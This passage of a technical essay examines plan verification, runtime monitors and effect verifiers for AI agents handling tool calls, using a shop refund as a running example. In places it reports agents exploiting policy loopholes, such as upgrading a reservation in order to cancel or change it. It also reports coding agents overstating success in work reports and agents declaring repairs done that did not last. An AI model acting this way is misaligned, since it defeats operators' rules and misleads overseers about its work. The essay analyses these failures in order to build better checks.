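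He and colleagues also report that, while auditing the results, they corrected rules they had encoded wrongly and added missing ones. This is a sensible way to improve the rules, but the final version partly reflects these particular tasks. A shop that used the system on new requests should expect to find more gaps.

The scoring can also penalize the baselines for skipping a required tool call when their result is correct. The airline rule requires a call to the tool that checks for flown flights. An agent that skipped this call but correctly worked out from the flight dates in the reservation that the passenger hadn't travelled would still violate the rule. On Toolathlon, an agent violates a rule if it writes a file without listing the folder first, even if the file is right.

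The number of completed tasks doesn't depend on these rules, so it is a fairer comparison. By that measure, Soteria is ahead of the best baseline in seven of the 12 rows, level in three and behind in two. With Opus on Airline tasks, its lead falls from 32 percentage points to 18, which is still large. On Toolathlon, Opus without safeguards completed 13 of the 43 tasks and Soteria completed eight. Eight of the 13 tasks Opus completed without safeguards involved a violation, so which result is better depends on how serious the violations were. It is probably worth losing some tasks to enforce the Toolathlon rule against commands that delete whole folders, but harder to justify losing them over an unlisted folder.

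### Where the improvement came from

On Retail tasks, much of the improvement seems to come from giving the model clear instructions. In 23 tasks, Opus without safeguards gathered all the right information and then passed the customer to a human. When a task required a change to the shop's records, it made the expected call only 57% of the time. With Soteria, it always made that call, because the plan specified which change to make and when.

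A model that reasons for longer may need less of this help. He and colleagues set the reasoning effort to low wherever a model offered the choice, and Opus completed 53.5% of the Retail tasks without safeguards. Anthropic, which develops Opus, reports 91.89% for the same model on τ²-Retail at maximum effort, averaged over five trials, slightly above Soteria's 90.4%. The two test set-ups may differ in other ways, and Anthropic's figure doesn't count violations of He and colleagues' rules. Still, the comparison suggests that much of Soteria's lead in completed tasks could disappear if the baseline model reasoned for longer.

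He and colleagues also added the parts of Soteria one at a time, on the 50 Airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Proof added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The proof on its own made little difference. It prevented three violations per model and raised GPT-5.4-mini's success by one task. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed, so the likely explanation is that the executor often did something that wasn't in the plan.

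The largest gain came with the monitor, and for Gemini that gain came entirely from how success is defined. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, but afterwards none of the completed tasks contained a violation. They didn't test the monitor without a plan, so their results don't show how much the plan and its proof add once a good monitor is in place.

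AgentSpec comes closest to that missing test. With GPT-5.4-mini, it reached 50% in the main comparison, against 60% for Soteria. He and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, allowing Soteria three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

So the case for checking a plan in advance depends more on logic than on these numbers. A monitor that tests one call at a time would have allowed the €40 refund on order 1182, and no later check could have prevented it. The experiments don't show how often real plans contain this kind of conflict.

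### Rules that let a bad plan through

A proof is only as good as the rules it uses. One of the Airline rules limits gift-card payments to the card's balance. As printed, it requires an earlier lookup of the customer's profile that showed a large enough balance, but the lookup doesn't have to be recent. An agent could check the balance once and then pay for two bookings that together cost more than the card holds.

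A refund rule written in the same way would miss the conflict in order 1182. Step 1 shows that €90 is left, so the rule accepts a refund of €40 and another of €60, because each is below €90. Total refunds would then reach €130, though the customer paid only €120. The verifier and the monitor would both miss this because they use the same rule. The shop could require a new lookup between the refunds, or pass the updated record from one refund to the next, as in the plan above. Even then, an executor that departed from the plan and gave the second refund the old record would satisfy the tool's precondition. The shop can catch this by having the monitor read the order itself.

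Sometimes every step follows the rules but the plan as a whole defeats their purpose. In one Airline run without safeguards, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the policy allows business-class passengers to cancel. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their printed rules would allow it if the agent checked for flown flights and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, since the new lookup would show a business-class ticket.

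*Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's account of a similar case. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows passengers to change their cabin class. The model found that it could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. It stopped doing this when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent indirect modifications as well as direct ones. Anthropic left the Airline tasks out of its report on Opus 4.6 because the benchmark still had these loopholes, which is another reason to be careful with the Airline results. In a contract, an old value could also block this kind of workaround. If the cancellation rule referred to the cabin class at the start of the conversation, a later upgrade wouldn't help.

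The proof also assumes that the order changes only as the plan describes. Since an employee may refund something in the meantime, the executor still has to test the precondition on current figures immediately before each refund.

Finally, He and colleagues assume that the tool contracts describe the tools correctly. The monitor tests this assumption only by checking what the tool returns. If the refund tool returned a record with a total of €70 but the customer had received no payment, the postcondition would still hold and the executor would continue the verified plan.

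## Why contracts fail on effects outside the program

A clause can test only what the executor can read. If a program changes its own variable, the clause can test that variable directly. But the shop wants €40 to reach the customer's bank account, which the executor can't read. The clause has to test records of the payment instead, so it can be true even when the payment has gone wrong.

### The world and the machine

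In the 1990s, the software researcher Michael Jackson described this as the gap between the world and the machine. The machine is the computer with the software under development, and the world is the part of reality it should affect. In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), Jackson places requirements in the world because that is where people notice whether the machine works. But the machine can observe and control only the events and states it shares with the world.

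In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), Jackson and Zave use the example of a turnstile at a zoo. Nobody may enter without paying, so entries must never exceed coins. The turnstile's computer receives a signal for each coin and each push on the barrier, but none when a visitor enters. It has to rely on the mechanism, which makes every visitor push before entering and doesn't let the next visitor push until the last one is inside. The computer locks the barrier whenever pushes equal coins. The result is

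entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The mechanism guarantees that entries never exceed pushes, and the computer guarantees that pushes never exceed coins. Jackson writes the general pattern as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that *R* follows from *E* and *S*. For the refund, the three letters could stand for the following:

- *R*, the requirement: the customer receives another €40.
- *S*, the specification: the executor requests a €40 refund, and the provider's record then shows a total of €70.
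- *E*, the assumption about the environment: when the provider's record shows a refund, the money reaches the customer.

A runtime check can test *S*. If *E* is false, the check passes and the customer gets nothing.

The turnstile's assumptions are fairly safe because they describe a solid piece of metal. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold because of natural laws from two weaker kinds of assumption: hypotheses about the world, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, and expectations about how people will behave. The refund plan depends mostly on these weaker kinds, such as the expectation that no employee will work on the order at the same time.

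### ToolGate's record of the world

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a system for AI tool calls, illustrates this dependence. It gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, and keeps a record of what the agent has established so far. Each entry has a name, a value and a type. For order 1182, the record might contain `paid = 120` and `refunded = 30`, both integers.

ToolGate checks a tool's precondition against this record and runs the tool only if the precondition holds. It then checks the postcondition against the record and the tool's result. If the postcondition holds, ToolGate updates the record. Otherwise, it discards the result, leaves the record unchanged and tries the next suitable tool. In one example, a weather service returns the temperature and conditions but not the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the answer and calls another service.

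Hoare's postcondition describes the state after the program has run, but ToolGate's postcondition compares an old record with a tool's response. Neither the record nor the response is the state of the outside system after the call.

The checks are still useful. On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real tools, GPT-5.2 averaged a 57.0% success rate with both checks, 52.5% without the preconditions and 46.2% without the postconditions. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test environment was largely static, so these results don't show what happens when the record goes out of date.

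ToolGate's record is like the expected stock in Jackson's example of a warehouse. The expected stock is all recorded deliveries minus all recorded withdrawals, while the actual stock is the number of items on the shelves. The two are equal only if nobody steals anything, which is a claim about the world that arithmetic cannot establish.

Suppose an employee refunds €10 on order 1182 and the record doesn't include it. The refund tool then pays €40 and correctly returns a new total of €80. The postcondition requires 30 + 40 = 70, so ToolGate discards the result and keeps the old total of €30. If the shop also has a bank-transfer tool, its precondition holds on the old record, and the customer could receive a second €40. ToolGate's instructions encourage the model to try other tools when one fails, which is sensible for fetching a weather report but dangerous for making a payment.

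A simplified contract in the paper, for a tool that lists the files in a folder, has the same weakness. Its postcondition requires the result to match the list already in the record. If someone has added a file since that list was recorded, ToolGate rejects the tool's correct result.

Liu and colleagues also sketch a proof that every run is safe, but they define safety in terms of the record. A step is safe if, whenever ToolGate accepts a result, the postcondition holds and ToolGate updates the record accordingly. If ToolGate rejects the result, the step automatically counts as safe, even if the tool has already moved money.

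### Reach

A check can't confirm a promised effect that the executor has no way to observe. Step 3 of the refund plan sends the customer an email. The mail server accepts the message, the tool returns "accepted", and a postcondition that tests for this word holds. But the customer may still not learn about her refund, because a spam filter may delete the message or she may have stopped using that address.

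A mistake of this kind contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. As Jackson recounts, the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down precisely what "valve shut" meant.

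The name `refunded` could cause similar trouble. It might mean the total the shop has requested, the total the provider has accepted, or the total the customer has received. All three may be €70 on a normal day, but they differ when a payment fails, which is when the shop most needs the check.

Some requirements are too strong for any machine to fulfil. In Jackson and Zave's example, a zoo wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter, but a police cordon or other visitors in the queue might stop them. Jackson and Zave therefore require only that the machine not prevent anyone who has paid from entering. Similarly, the contract for the email step could guarantee only that the mail server has accepted a message that states the right amount and is addressed to the address on the order. The message could still get lost, but nobody would mistake the check for proof that the customer has read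 it.

ToolGate rejected 6.3% of all calls because the result was empty, often when the tool had reported success. A check of the tool result can catch an empty list but not a lost email, because the loss doesn't show in the result.

### Time before the act

A precondition can be true when the executor tests it and false when the tool acts. In the earlier case, the executor's test, 40 ≤ 90, is true, but a colleague then refunds €60, so the condition is 40 ≤ 30 when the call reaches the provider. Unless the provider or the tool checks the limit again, total refunds reach €130 on a payment of €120.

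In *The World and the Machine*, Wayne gives a small model of bank transfers in which each cheque tests the balance in one step and withdraws the money in the next. Other cheques can run between those steps. If an account holds 5 and two cheques for 5 both pass the test before either withdraws, the balance falls to −5, even though each cheque checked the balance correctly.

The turnstile avoids this problem because its hardware leaves enough time. A hydraulic damper guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the visitor's entry, and at least another 10 before the next push. After a push that uses up the last coin, the computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. A payment provider doesn't guarantee any minimum time between one employee's refund and the next.

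Testing the clause immediately before the call shortens the gap. Suppose colleagues make refunds on a disputed order at random, once an hour on average. The chance that one falls within a one-minute gap is about 1.7%, and within a one-second gap about 0.03%. That may be good enough for a €40 refund, but a shop that handles a million disputed orders would still expect almost 300 such cases with the one-second gap.

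### Waiting instead of failing

Meyer had left open what a precondition should mean when several processes use the same object. Eiffel's answer is SCOOP (Simple Concurrent Object-Oriented Programming), which he first published in 1993 and which became a standard part of the EiffelStudio development system in 2011. In SCOOP, a false precondition on a shared object makes the caller wait. For the refund, a routine could look like this:

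```
refund_when_possible (order: separate ORDER; amount: INTEGER)
    require
        amount > 0
        amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
    do
        order.refund (amount)
    end
```

The word `separate` means that a different processor may handle the order. In SCOOP, a processor is a thread of control that carries out every operation on the objects assigned to it. Before the routine starts, SCOOP gives it exclusive access to the order and tests the condition on the remaining payment. If the condition is true, the routine runs while other processors that need the order wait. If it is false, SCOOP releases the order and tries again later. The clause `amount > 0` doesn't depend on the shared order, so waiting can't make it true, and if it is false, the caller still has a bug.

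This closes the gap between the check and the act. If the colleague's €60 refund goes first, the executor's routine finds only €30 left and waits. If the executor's refund goes first, the colleague's has to wait because only €50 is left.

Waiting makes sense if somebody will eventually make the condition true. A process that wants to add an item to a full queue can wait for another process to remove one. But refunds only use up the customer's payment, so the executor might wait forever for the missing €10. It would be better to stop and ask for a new amount.

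The lock is harder to transfer to a plan. SCOOP can enforce it because every access to the order goes through the order's processor. The executor has no such control over a payment provider. A lock in the shop's software wouldn't stop an employee who issues a refund on the provider's website, or a bank that reverses the original payment after a complaint. Even if the provider offered a lock, a language model might hold it for minutes while deciding what to do, and nobody else could help the customer in the meantime.

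### Interference

Other people's actions can also make a correct step look wrong. Suppose the executor saves the old refund total of €30, and the refund tool pays €40. Before the executor reads the order again, a colleague refunds €10 for a late delivery. The total is now €80, so `refunded = 70` and `refunded = old refunded + 40` are both false. The executor reports a violation and holds the email, although the step paid the €40 correctly. If it also tried to correct the total, it would take back the colleague's €10 refund from the customer.

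Interference can also hide mistakes. If the tool mistakenly pays only €30 and the colleague refunds €10, the total is €70 and both clauses hold.

The planner could loosen the clause to `refunded >= 70`. That would accept the €80, but it would also accept the €110 that results from a double payment. Many combinations of refunds lead to the same total. Hoare's triple avoids this problem because it assumes that only the program changes the variables between the start and the end. On a shared order, the clause would have to identify this particular refund, which is possible only if the provider keeps a separate entry for it that the executor can read.

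### Irreversibility

If a postcondition is false, an Eiffel routine can restore the old values and try again. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example where this is impossible. An agent has €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they are €100 over budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so it loses the €900.

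Each booking was within the budget on its own, so only a check of the whole plan, with both prices known in advance, could have prevented this. A travel site can quote a price without selling a ticket, but an agent in a negotiation can't find out how the other side will react to an offer without making it.

Sometimes an agent can undo its own action but not what other people have done in response. In another of their examples, a supplier starts to act on an offer that the agent later withdraws. Similarly, if the email to the customer of order 1182 wrongly promises €400 and the shop corrects it an hour later, she may already have spent the money.

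The shop therefore has to rely mainly on preconditions for irreversible steps. These are also less reliable when the record is changing, because the executor may check them against outdated figures.

### Side effects no clause mentions

A step can satisfy every clause of its contract and still change something that nobody thought to check. The payment provider might automatically send its own email about each refund. The customer then gets two messages about €40 and may expect €80. The refund total is right, her other orders are unchanged and the shop's outbox contains one new message, so no clause fails.

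A frame condition covers an effect outside the program only if the executor can read the affected record. ToolGate has a related problem. When its file-listing tool succeeds, ToolGate adds the list to its own record and leaves the other entries unchanged. If a refund tool with the same kind of update also cancelled the customer's voucher, ToolGate's record would still show the voucher, and a later step could rely on it.

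It is often hard to know in advance which parts of the world matter. Van Lamsweerde describes a car that releases the handbrake automatically when the engine speed rises, since this suggests the driver wants to start moving. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so a driver who only wants to cool the car could release the handbrake. He concludes that whoever designs the handbrake control has to consider the air conditioning, even though the two seem unrelated.

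### Eight anomalies in workflows

Trofimov and Novikov have tried to catalogue what can go wrong when an agent's workflow changes the outside world. They keep two things apart, what happened and what the agent's software was able to observe. A double refund would look like this in their notation:

```
attempt(a1, refund_40)
externalize(a1, e1)       # the customer receives €40
observe(a1, unknown)      # the provider's answer gets lost
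attempt(a2, refund_40)    # the executor tries again
externalize(a2, e2)       # she receives another €40
```

After the third line, the refund has definitely happened. Only the executor's information is incomplete.

They call an execution safe if its surviving effects are consistent with how the workflow ended. An effect survives if it occurred and nothing has neutralised it since. For example, one €40 refund and one email should survive if the refund plan succeeds, but neither should survive if the shop cancels the plan.

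This definition leads to eight anomalies. The first three rows of the table concern uncertainty about an outcome, the next three the structure of a single workflow, and the last two its contact with other agents or people:

| Anomaly | Example for the shop | What the tool would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The provider's answer gets lost, the executor calls again, and the customer receives €80 | A way to recognise both calls as the same refund |
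| Missing committed effect | The answer gets lost and the executor sends the email, but there was no refund | A reliable answer about whether the refund happened |
| Orphaned compensation | The answer gets lost and the executor takes €40 off her store credit, without knowing whether there was a refund to reverse | A reliable answer before anyone reverses the refund |
| Uncompensated residue | The shop cancels the plan after paying and can't get the €40 back | A way to undo the refund, or to delay it until the plan is final |
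| Premature externalization | The email goes out before a manager has approved the refund, and the manager refuses | A preview, or a provisional refund that expires |
| Contaminated speculation | The executor tries two solutions in parallel, and the email from one promises a voucher that the other reserved and then cancelled | Stable identifiers that show which action relied on which |
| Conflicting externalization | The executor and a colleague both read a total of €30 and overwrite it, one with €70 and the other with €40 | Rules for the order in which others may change the record |
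| Phantom compensation | The shop withdraws a voucher, but the customer has already ordered something because of it | Control over who can see an effect, and when |

The colleague's extra €10 isn't an anomaly in this sense, because two additions lead to the same total in either order; the violation comes from the clause. Trofimov and Novikov also leave out errors in reading shared data. If a colleague refunds €60 after the check and the shop then cancels the plan, their catalogue therefore covers the lost money but not the outdated reading that caused the loss. It also excludes planning mistakes and tools with false descriptions. They argue that each group of anomalies is complete within their model, but they haven't yet proved it.

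### When no answer comes back

The catalogue is most useful when a tool call ends without a response. If the executor repeats the refund, it may pay twice. If it carries on, it may send an email with false information. If it reverses the refund, it may take money the customer never received, and if it abandons the plan, it may leave an unintended payment in place. Waiting creates no new error but leaves the customer's complaint unresolved.

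Trofimov and Novikov argue that no strategy on the executor's side can avoid this choice. The tool has to help, for example by reporting the status of an earlier call or by accepting a repeated call without paying again. They give three other limits. If two irreversible changes conflict and nothing controls their order, no general method can repair the result. The agent can't undo an outsider's reaction. And several irreversible effects on different tools can't happen as a single unit unless the tools support it. Without that support, a crash can always occur between the refund and the email.

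They also compared six existing or proposed systems for running agents, based on what their developers claim. None covers all eight anomalies.

### What tools declare today

An executor can use such help only if it knows that a tool offers it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface that lets a tool's developer attach four optional true-or-false hints but doesn't enforce them. The hints indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world.

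None of these hints fully expresses any of the abilities in the table. The hint about repeated calls comes closest, but it doesn't give the executor an identifier for each intended refund. If the customer returns two items worth €40 each, the second refund looks the same as a repeat of the first. A later version of MCP added an experimental way to check the status of a long-running call using a reference number issued by the tool, but that number can also get lost before it reaches the executor.

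Trofimov and Novikov examined the official MCP registry in July 2026 to find out how developers use the hints. They queried all 9,234 servers that offered remote access, and 4,838 returned a list of tools, 98,291 tools in total. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of the tools, all with the same four fields filled in. Without that publisher's tools, the share with at least one hint was 52.8%.

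Even a completed field may contain little information. Developers had set the hint about destructive actions for 65.8% of the tools, but the hint has no meaning for a tool that only reads data. The value was meaningful for only 12.9% of the tools, and 3.1% were marked as able to destroy something.

These figures come from what developers declare. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census doesn't measure how often the anomalies occur. Some tools may well prevent double payments internally, but an executor that relies on the hints can't identify them, so it still can't safely repeat the refund after a lost answer.

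## Building checks that look at the outside world

When the refund tool's response is lost, the executor needs another way to find out whether the refund happened. An effect verifier is a read-only routine that checks whether a promised effect has occurred in the outside system. For order 1182, it could look up the payment provider's list of refunds instead of relying on the tool's response or the executor's own account.

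### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared what coding agents told developers with logs of the agents' work. They annotated 435 work reports, each from a different session. In 162 of them (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went further than the evidence in the log.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they used a separate collection of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories:

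| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports that it has updated a pull request, but it sent the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 open to-do items, but the folder contains 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent claims that a program prints no closing message in a trial run, but a user's trial run shows one |
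| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports the new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

The agents had often done real work. In the pull-request example, 225 tests passed and the upload succeeded but went to the wrong destination. The refund plan's executor could make the same kind of mistake by refunding €40 on order 1128. A verifier must therefore confirm that its evidence is about the right order, customer and amount.

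The categories cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so hard-to-spot errors may be more common than the shares suggest. All the sessions came from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and the 37.2% may not apply to other kinds of work, such as handling refunds.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log of the work. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, while GPT-6 Astra, when simply asked to look for them, found 59.7%. But a detector that relies only on the log can't identify a misleading log. If the refund tool returned "success" without paying anyone, the log would support the executor's false report.

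### Choosing what to observe

Whoever builds the verifier first has to decide which record it should read. The shop has several candidates:

| Observation | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "I have refunded €40" | The executor | The executor may never have called the tool |
| A confirmation number | The refund tool | The provider may reject the refund later |
| `refunded` in the shop's database | The refund tool | The tool may change the figure without paying |
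| The list of refunds | The payment provider | The list may be out of date, or the customer's bank may reject the money |
| The customer's bank statement | Her bank | The shop can't read it |

Of these, the provider's list is the best one the shop can read, because neither the executor nor the refund tool writes it. It isn't completely independent, since a fault at the provider could affect both the list and the tool's answer. The shop could also check its own bank statement for the payment. The statement comes from a different company but may arrive a day or more later.

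The verifier should have a login that can list refunds but not make them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) also requires verifiers to be read-only, so that the executor can repeat a check without changing anything. It suggests reading the state directly, reading it repeatedly until it settles, or asking a language model to interpret records that have no fixed format. For a refund, reading the list directly is better, because comparing an order number and an amount doesn't need a model's judgment.

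The verifier also has to check the whole effect. In one of their examples, a tool records an invoice. If the tool stops halfway, the invoice's row may exist without the right amount, so the postcondition tests the invoice number and amount as well as the row's existence.

### Three verdicts and a waiting time

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues let the verifier return true, false or unknown. For a single refund request, the verdicts could mean the following:

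- True: the list contains exactly one matching refund, and the provider has marked it as completed.
- False: the provider has rejected the refund, or the list shows something the promise rules out, such as two matching refunds.
- Unknown: the provider is offline, the refund is pending, or the list contains no matching refund but may be out of date.

A missing entry is the hardest case. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 refunds that time out have gone through, and the provider's list shows 95% of completed refunds within ten seconds. After ten seconds, 145 entries would be missing, 100 because there was no refund and 45 because the refund isn't listed yet. An executor that paid again whenever the entry was missing would pay twice in 31% of those cases. If it waited until the list showed 99.9% of completed refunds, that share would fall below 1%.

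The waiting time should therefore depend on how far the provider's records can lag behind its payments. Until that time has passed, a missing entry means "unknown". Even after that, the original request might still be in a queue, so a definite rejection from the provider is better evidence than a missing entry.

A check can also return "true" too early. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents can repair faults in running business software. For one stress test, they changed a task so that an outside process restored a database fault about once a second and no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem after a test write to the database succeeded in the moment before the fault returned.

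The benchmark's outcome checks rejected all 11 reports. These checks normally measure errors and response times for 180 seconds of fresh traffic after the agent has stopped. Fu and colleagues treat the result as evidence about their verifier rather than the agents, because they had made the task impossible. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. The test involved only one model configuration and a fault that returned every second. A 180-second check could miss a fault that returned once an hour.

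Short-lived repairs were common in their main experiment too, which had 3,000 runs on 20 tasks. The benchmark also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. In 782 runs, a change was in place when the agent declared success but didn't survive this. (The paper's tables disagree about the total number of failures, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

A refund can fail late in a similar way. The provider might mark it as completed, and the customer's bank might reject it two days later because her account is closed. The shop can still send the email as soon as the verifier returns "true", but the email should say that the shop has sent the money, not that she has received it. The verifier should check again once the period for rejections has passed.

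Each verdict needs its own response:

| Verdict | What the verifier found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| True | One completed refund of €40 | The executor sends the email |
| False | A definite rejection and no payment | The executor finds out why, then retries or offers store credit |
| False | The wrong amount, or two refunds | The executor holds the email and alerts an employee |
| Unknown, before the deadline | No answer, a pending refund, or a missing entry | The verifier waits and checks again |
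| Unknown, at the deadline | The same | The executor holds the email, neither repeats nor reverses the refund, and alerts an employee |

The algorithm that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues print returns "failure" if the last check was inconclusive, so it loses the "unknown" verdict. With a limit of one retry, the limit they used in their experiments, the printed algorithm also returns "failure" after the retry without checking whether the retry worked.

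The shop should test the verifier on an order with a known refund and on one without a refund. Fu and colleagues similarly require, for every task, that a scripted repair pass and an agent that does nothing fail.

### A double refund that passes every check

Even an accurate observation doesn't help if the clause tests the wrong thing. Suppose the refund step has only the tool's precondition, the postcondition `refunded = old refunded + 40` and the invariant. The first call pays the customer €40 and raises the total from €30 to €70, but the answer gets lost. The executor treats the timeout as a failure, reads the order again and restarts the step:

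| | First attempt | Retry |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | 30 | 70 |
| Precondition: `40 <= paid - refunded` | 40 <= 90, true | 40 <= 50, true |
| Total afterwards | 70 | 110 |
| Postcondition: `refunded = old refunded + 40` | Not tested, because the call timed out | 110 = 70 + 40, true |
| Invariant: `0 <= refunded <= paid` | Not tested | 0 <= 110 <= 120, true |

The customer has received €80 instead of €40, and every clause tested during the retry is true. Reading the total from the provider instead of the shop's database wouldn't help, because the provider would also correctly report €110.

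Keeping the old value of 30 from the first attempt, or adding the fixed clause `refunded = 70`, would reveal the mistake, but only after the second payment. A colleague's separate €10 refund would still cause a false alarm, because both clauses test a total rather than a single payment.

A request key solves this. It is a unique label for one intended refund, which the planner creates before the first attempt and the executor sends with every attempt:

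```
step 2: refund(order: 1182, amount: 40, key: "1182-jacket")

ensure    exactly one refund bears the key "1182-jacket"
          that refund is for order 1182
          that refund is for 40 euros
```

The promise is now that exactly one €40 refund has this key. Splitting the promise into three clauses also rules out an additional €4 refund with the same key.

After the answer is lost, the verifier searches the provider's list for the key. If it finds the completed refund, the executor can send the email without retrying. If the executor retries anyway, a provider that honours request keys recognises the repeat and doesn't pay again. One that only stores the key as a label pays twice, but then two refunds have the key and the first clause is false. A colleague's €10 refund doesn't affect any of this, and if the customer returns a second item worth €40, that refund gets its own key.

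Every attempt at the refund has to use the same key. If the retry had a new key, each key would belong to exactly one refund, and the double payment would pass the check again. The executor therefore has to save the key in storage that survives a crash before it makes the first call.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its data and a time interval. Their algorithm keeps the same key for its own retries, but if the agent made a new call for the same refund in the next interval, the key would change and the customer could be refunded twice. Two separate €40 refunds on the same order within one interval would also share a key, so the provider would ignore the second. Creating a key once for each intended refund avoids both problems.

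### Repeating and reversing actions

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, expresses the problem of the lost answer in a short formula. Let *h* be the history in which the refund went through and *h′* the one in which it didn't. The executor observes the same timeout in both, but the actions that are safe after *h* and those that are safe after *h′* have nothing in common:

*A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅.

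A more capable model might guess better, but it couldn't guarantee the right choice from the timeout alone. An effect verifier helps by checking whether the operation took effect. The other remedy is to make the next action safe in either case.

A call is idempotent if making it several times has the same effect as making it once. Setting an order's status to "closed" is idempotent, but refunding €40 isn't. A request key makes the refund idempotent if the provider honours it, at least for as long as the provider stores the key.

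A conditional call can also make a repeat safe. The executor could ask the provider to refund €40 only if the total refunded is still €30. After the first refund, the total is €70, so the provider rejects the repeat. The condition also blocks the payment if the total changes after the executor checks it. But the executor can't tell from the rejection alone who changed the total, so it still needs to look for its own refund.

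A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as deducting the extra €40 from the customer's next refund. If the second refund is still pending, the shop might be able to cancel it instead. The verifier should first confirm that there is something to offset. The compensating action also needs its own request key, because its answer can get lost too, and deducting €40 twice would leave the customer €40 short. If the provider keeps cancelled refunds on its list, the original promise has to exclude them, or the verifier will still count two refunds.

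Some steps can't be undone or safely repeated. A mail server may not recognise a repeated message, and nobody can take back an email the customer has read. The executor can look in the outbox, but if it still can't tell whether the email was sent, someone has to decide whether sending it twice would be worse than not sending it at all. A second copy is a minor nuisance, so sending the email again is reasonable.

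A second refund costs €40. If there is a 90% chance that the first one went through, repeating it costs €36 on average. Not repeating it delays the refund in the other 10% of cases, so repeating is worthwhile only if that delay would cost more than €360. It is therefore better to leave the refund to an employee. A plan should also place a step that nobody can safely repeat or reverse as late as possible, after the executor has verified everything the step depends on.

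### Does checking before retrying help?

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with Gemini Flash-Lite as the agent. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator introduced four kinds of fault with these probabilities:

| Fault | Low | Medium | High |
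|---|---|---|---|
| The answer gets lost after the request has gone out | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| A change isn't visible immediately | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Only part of the action happens | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| Someone else has changed the record | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The baseline agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out request keys. The other agent used a wrapper, a layer of software around the tools that checked the outside state before retrying and sent a key with each call. Each agent did each task 25 times at each fault level, for 300 runs in total:

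| Task | Faults | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper greatly reduced duplicates at the high fault level, and that reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. For customer activation, the paper's p-values at the low and medium levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper claims a significant reduction in every setting.

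The baseline agent was also unusually reckless because it was instructed not to check the outside world. The results show that blind retries are harmful, but they don't show how much the wrapper would help an agent that was free to check for itself.

The success rates are harder to interpret. At the high fault level, the wrapper succeeded in every activation run, although 20% of those runs contained duplicates. The printed postcondition may explain this, because it checks the customer's status and activation time but doesn't count the messages. It has the same weakness as the refund contract that accepted €110.

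A separate experiment on customer activation at the medium level compared three versions:

| Version | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, but never retry | About 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if the action seems not to have happened | About 72% | About 28% |

The version that never retried did best, though only slightly better than the last version. A likely explanation is that the verifier sometimes read an outdated record and returned "false", which led the agent to repeat an action that had already worked. If the simulated tools had honoured the request keys, those repeats should have had no effect, so the keys seem to have contributed little.

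Each task also had a hand-written verifier that could read the simulator's state. The experiment doesn't show how the method would work with a payment provider that reveals only part of its records.

### Correcting false final claims

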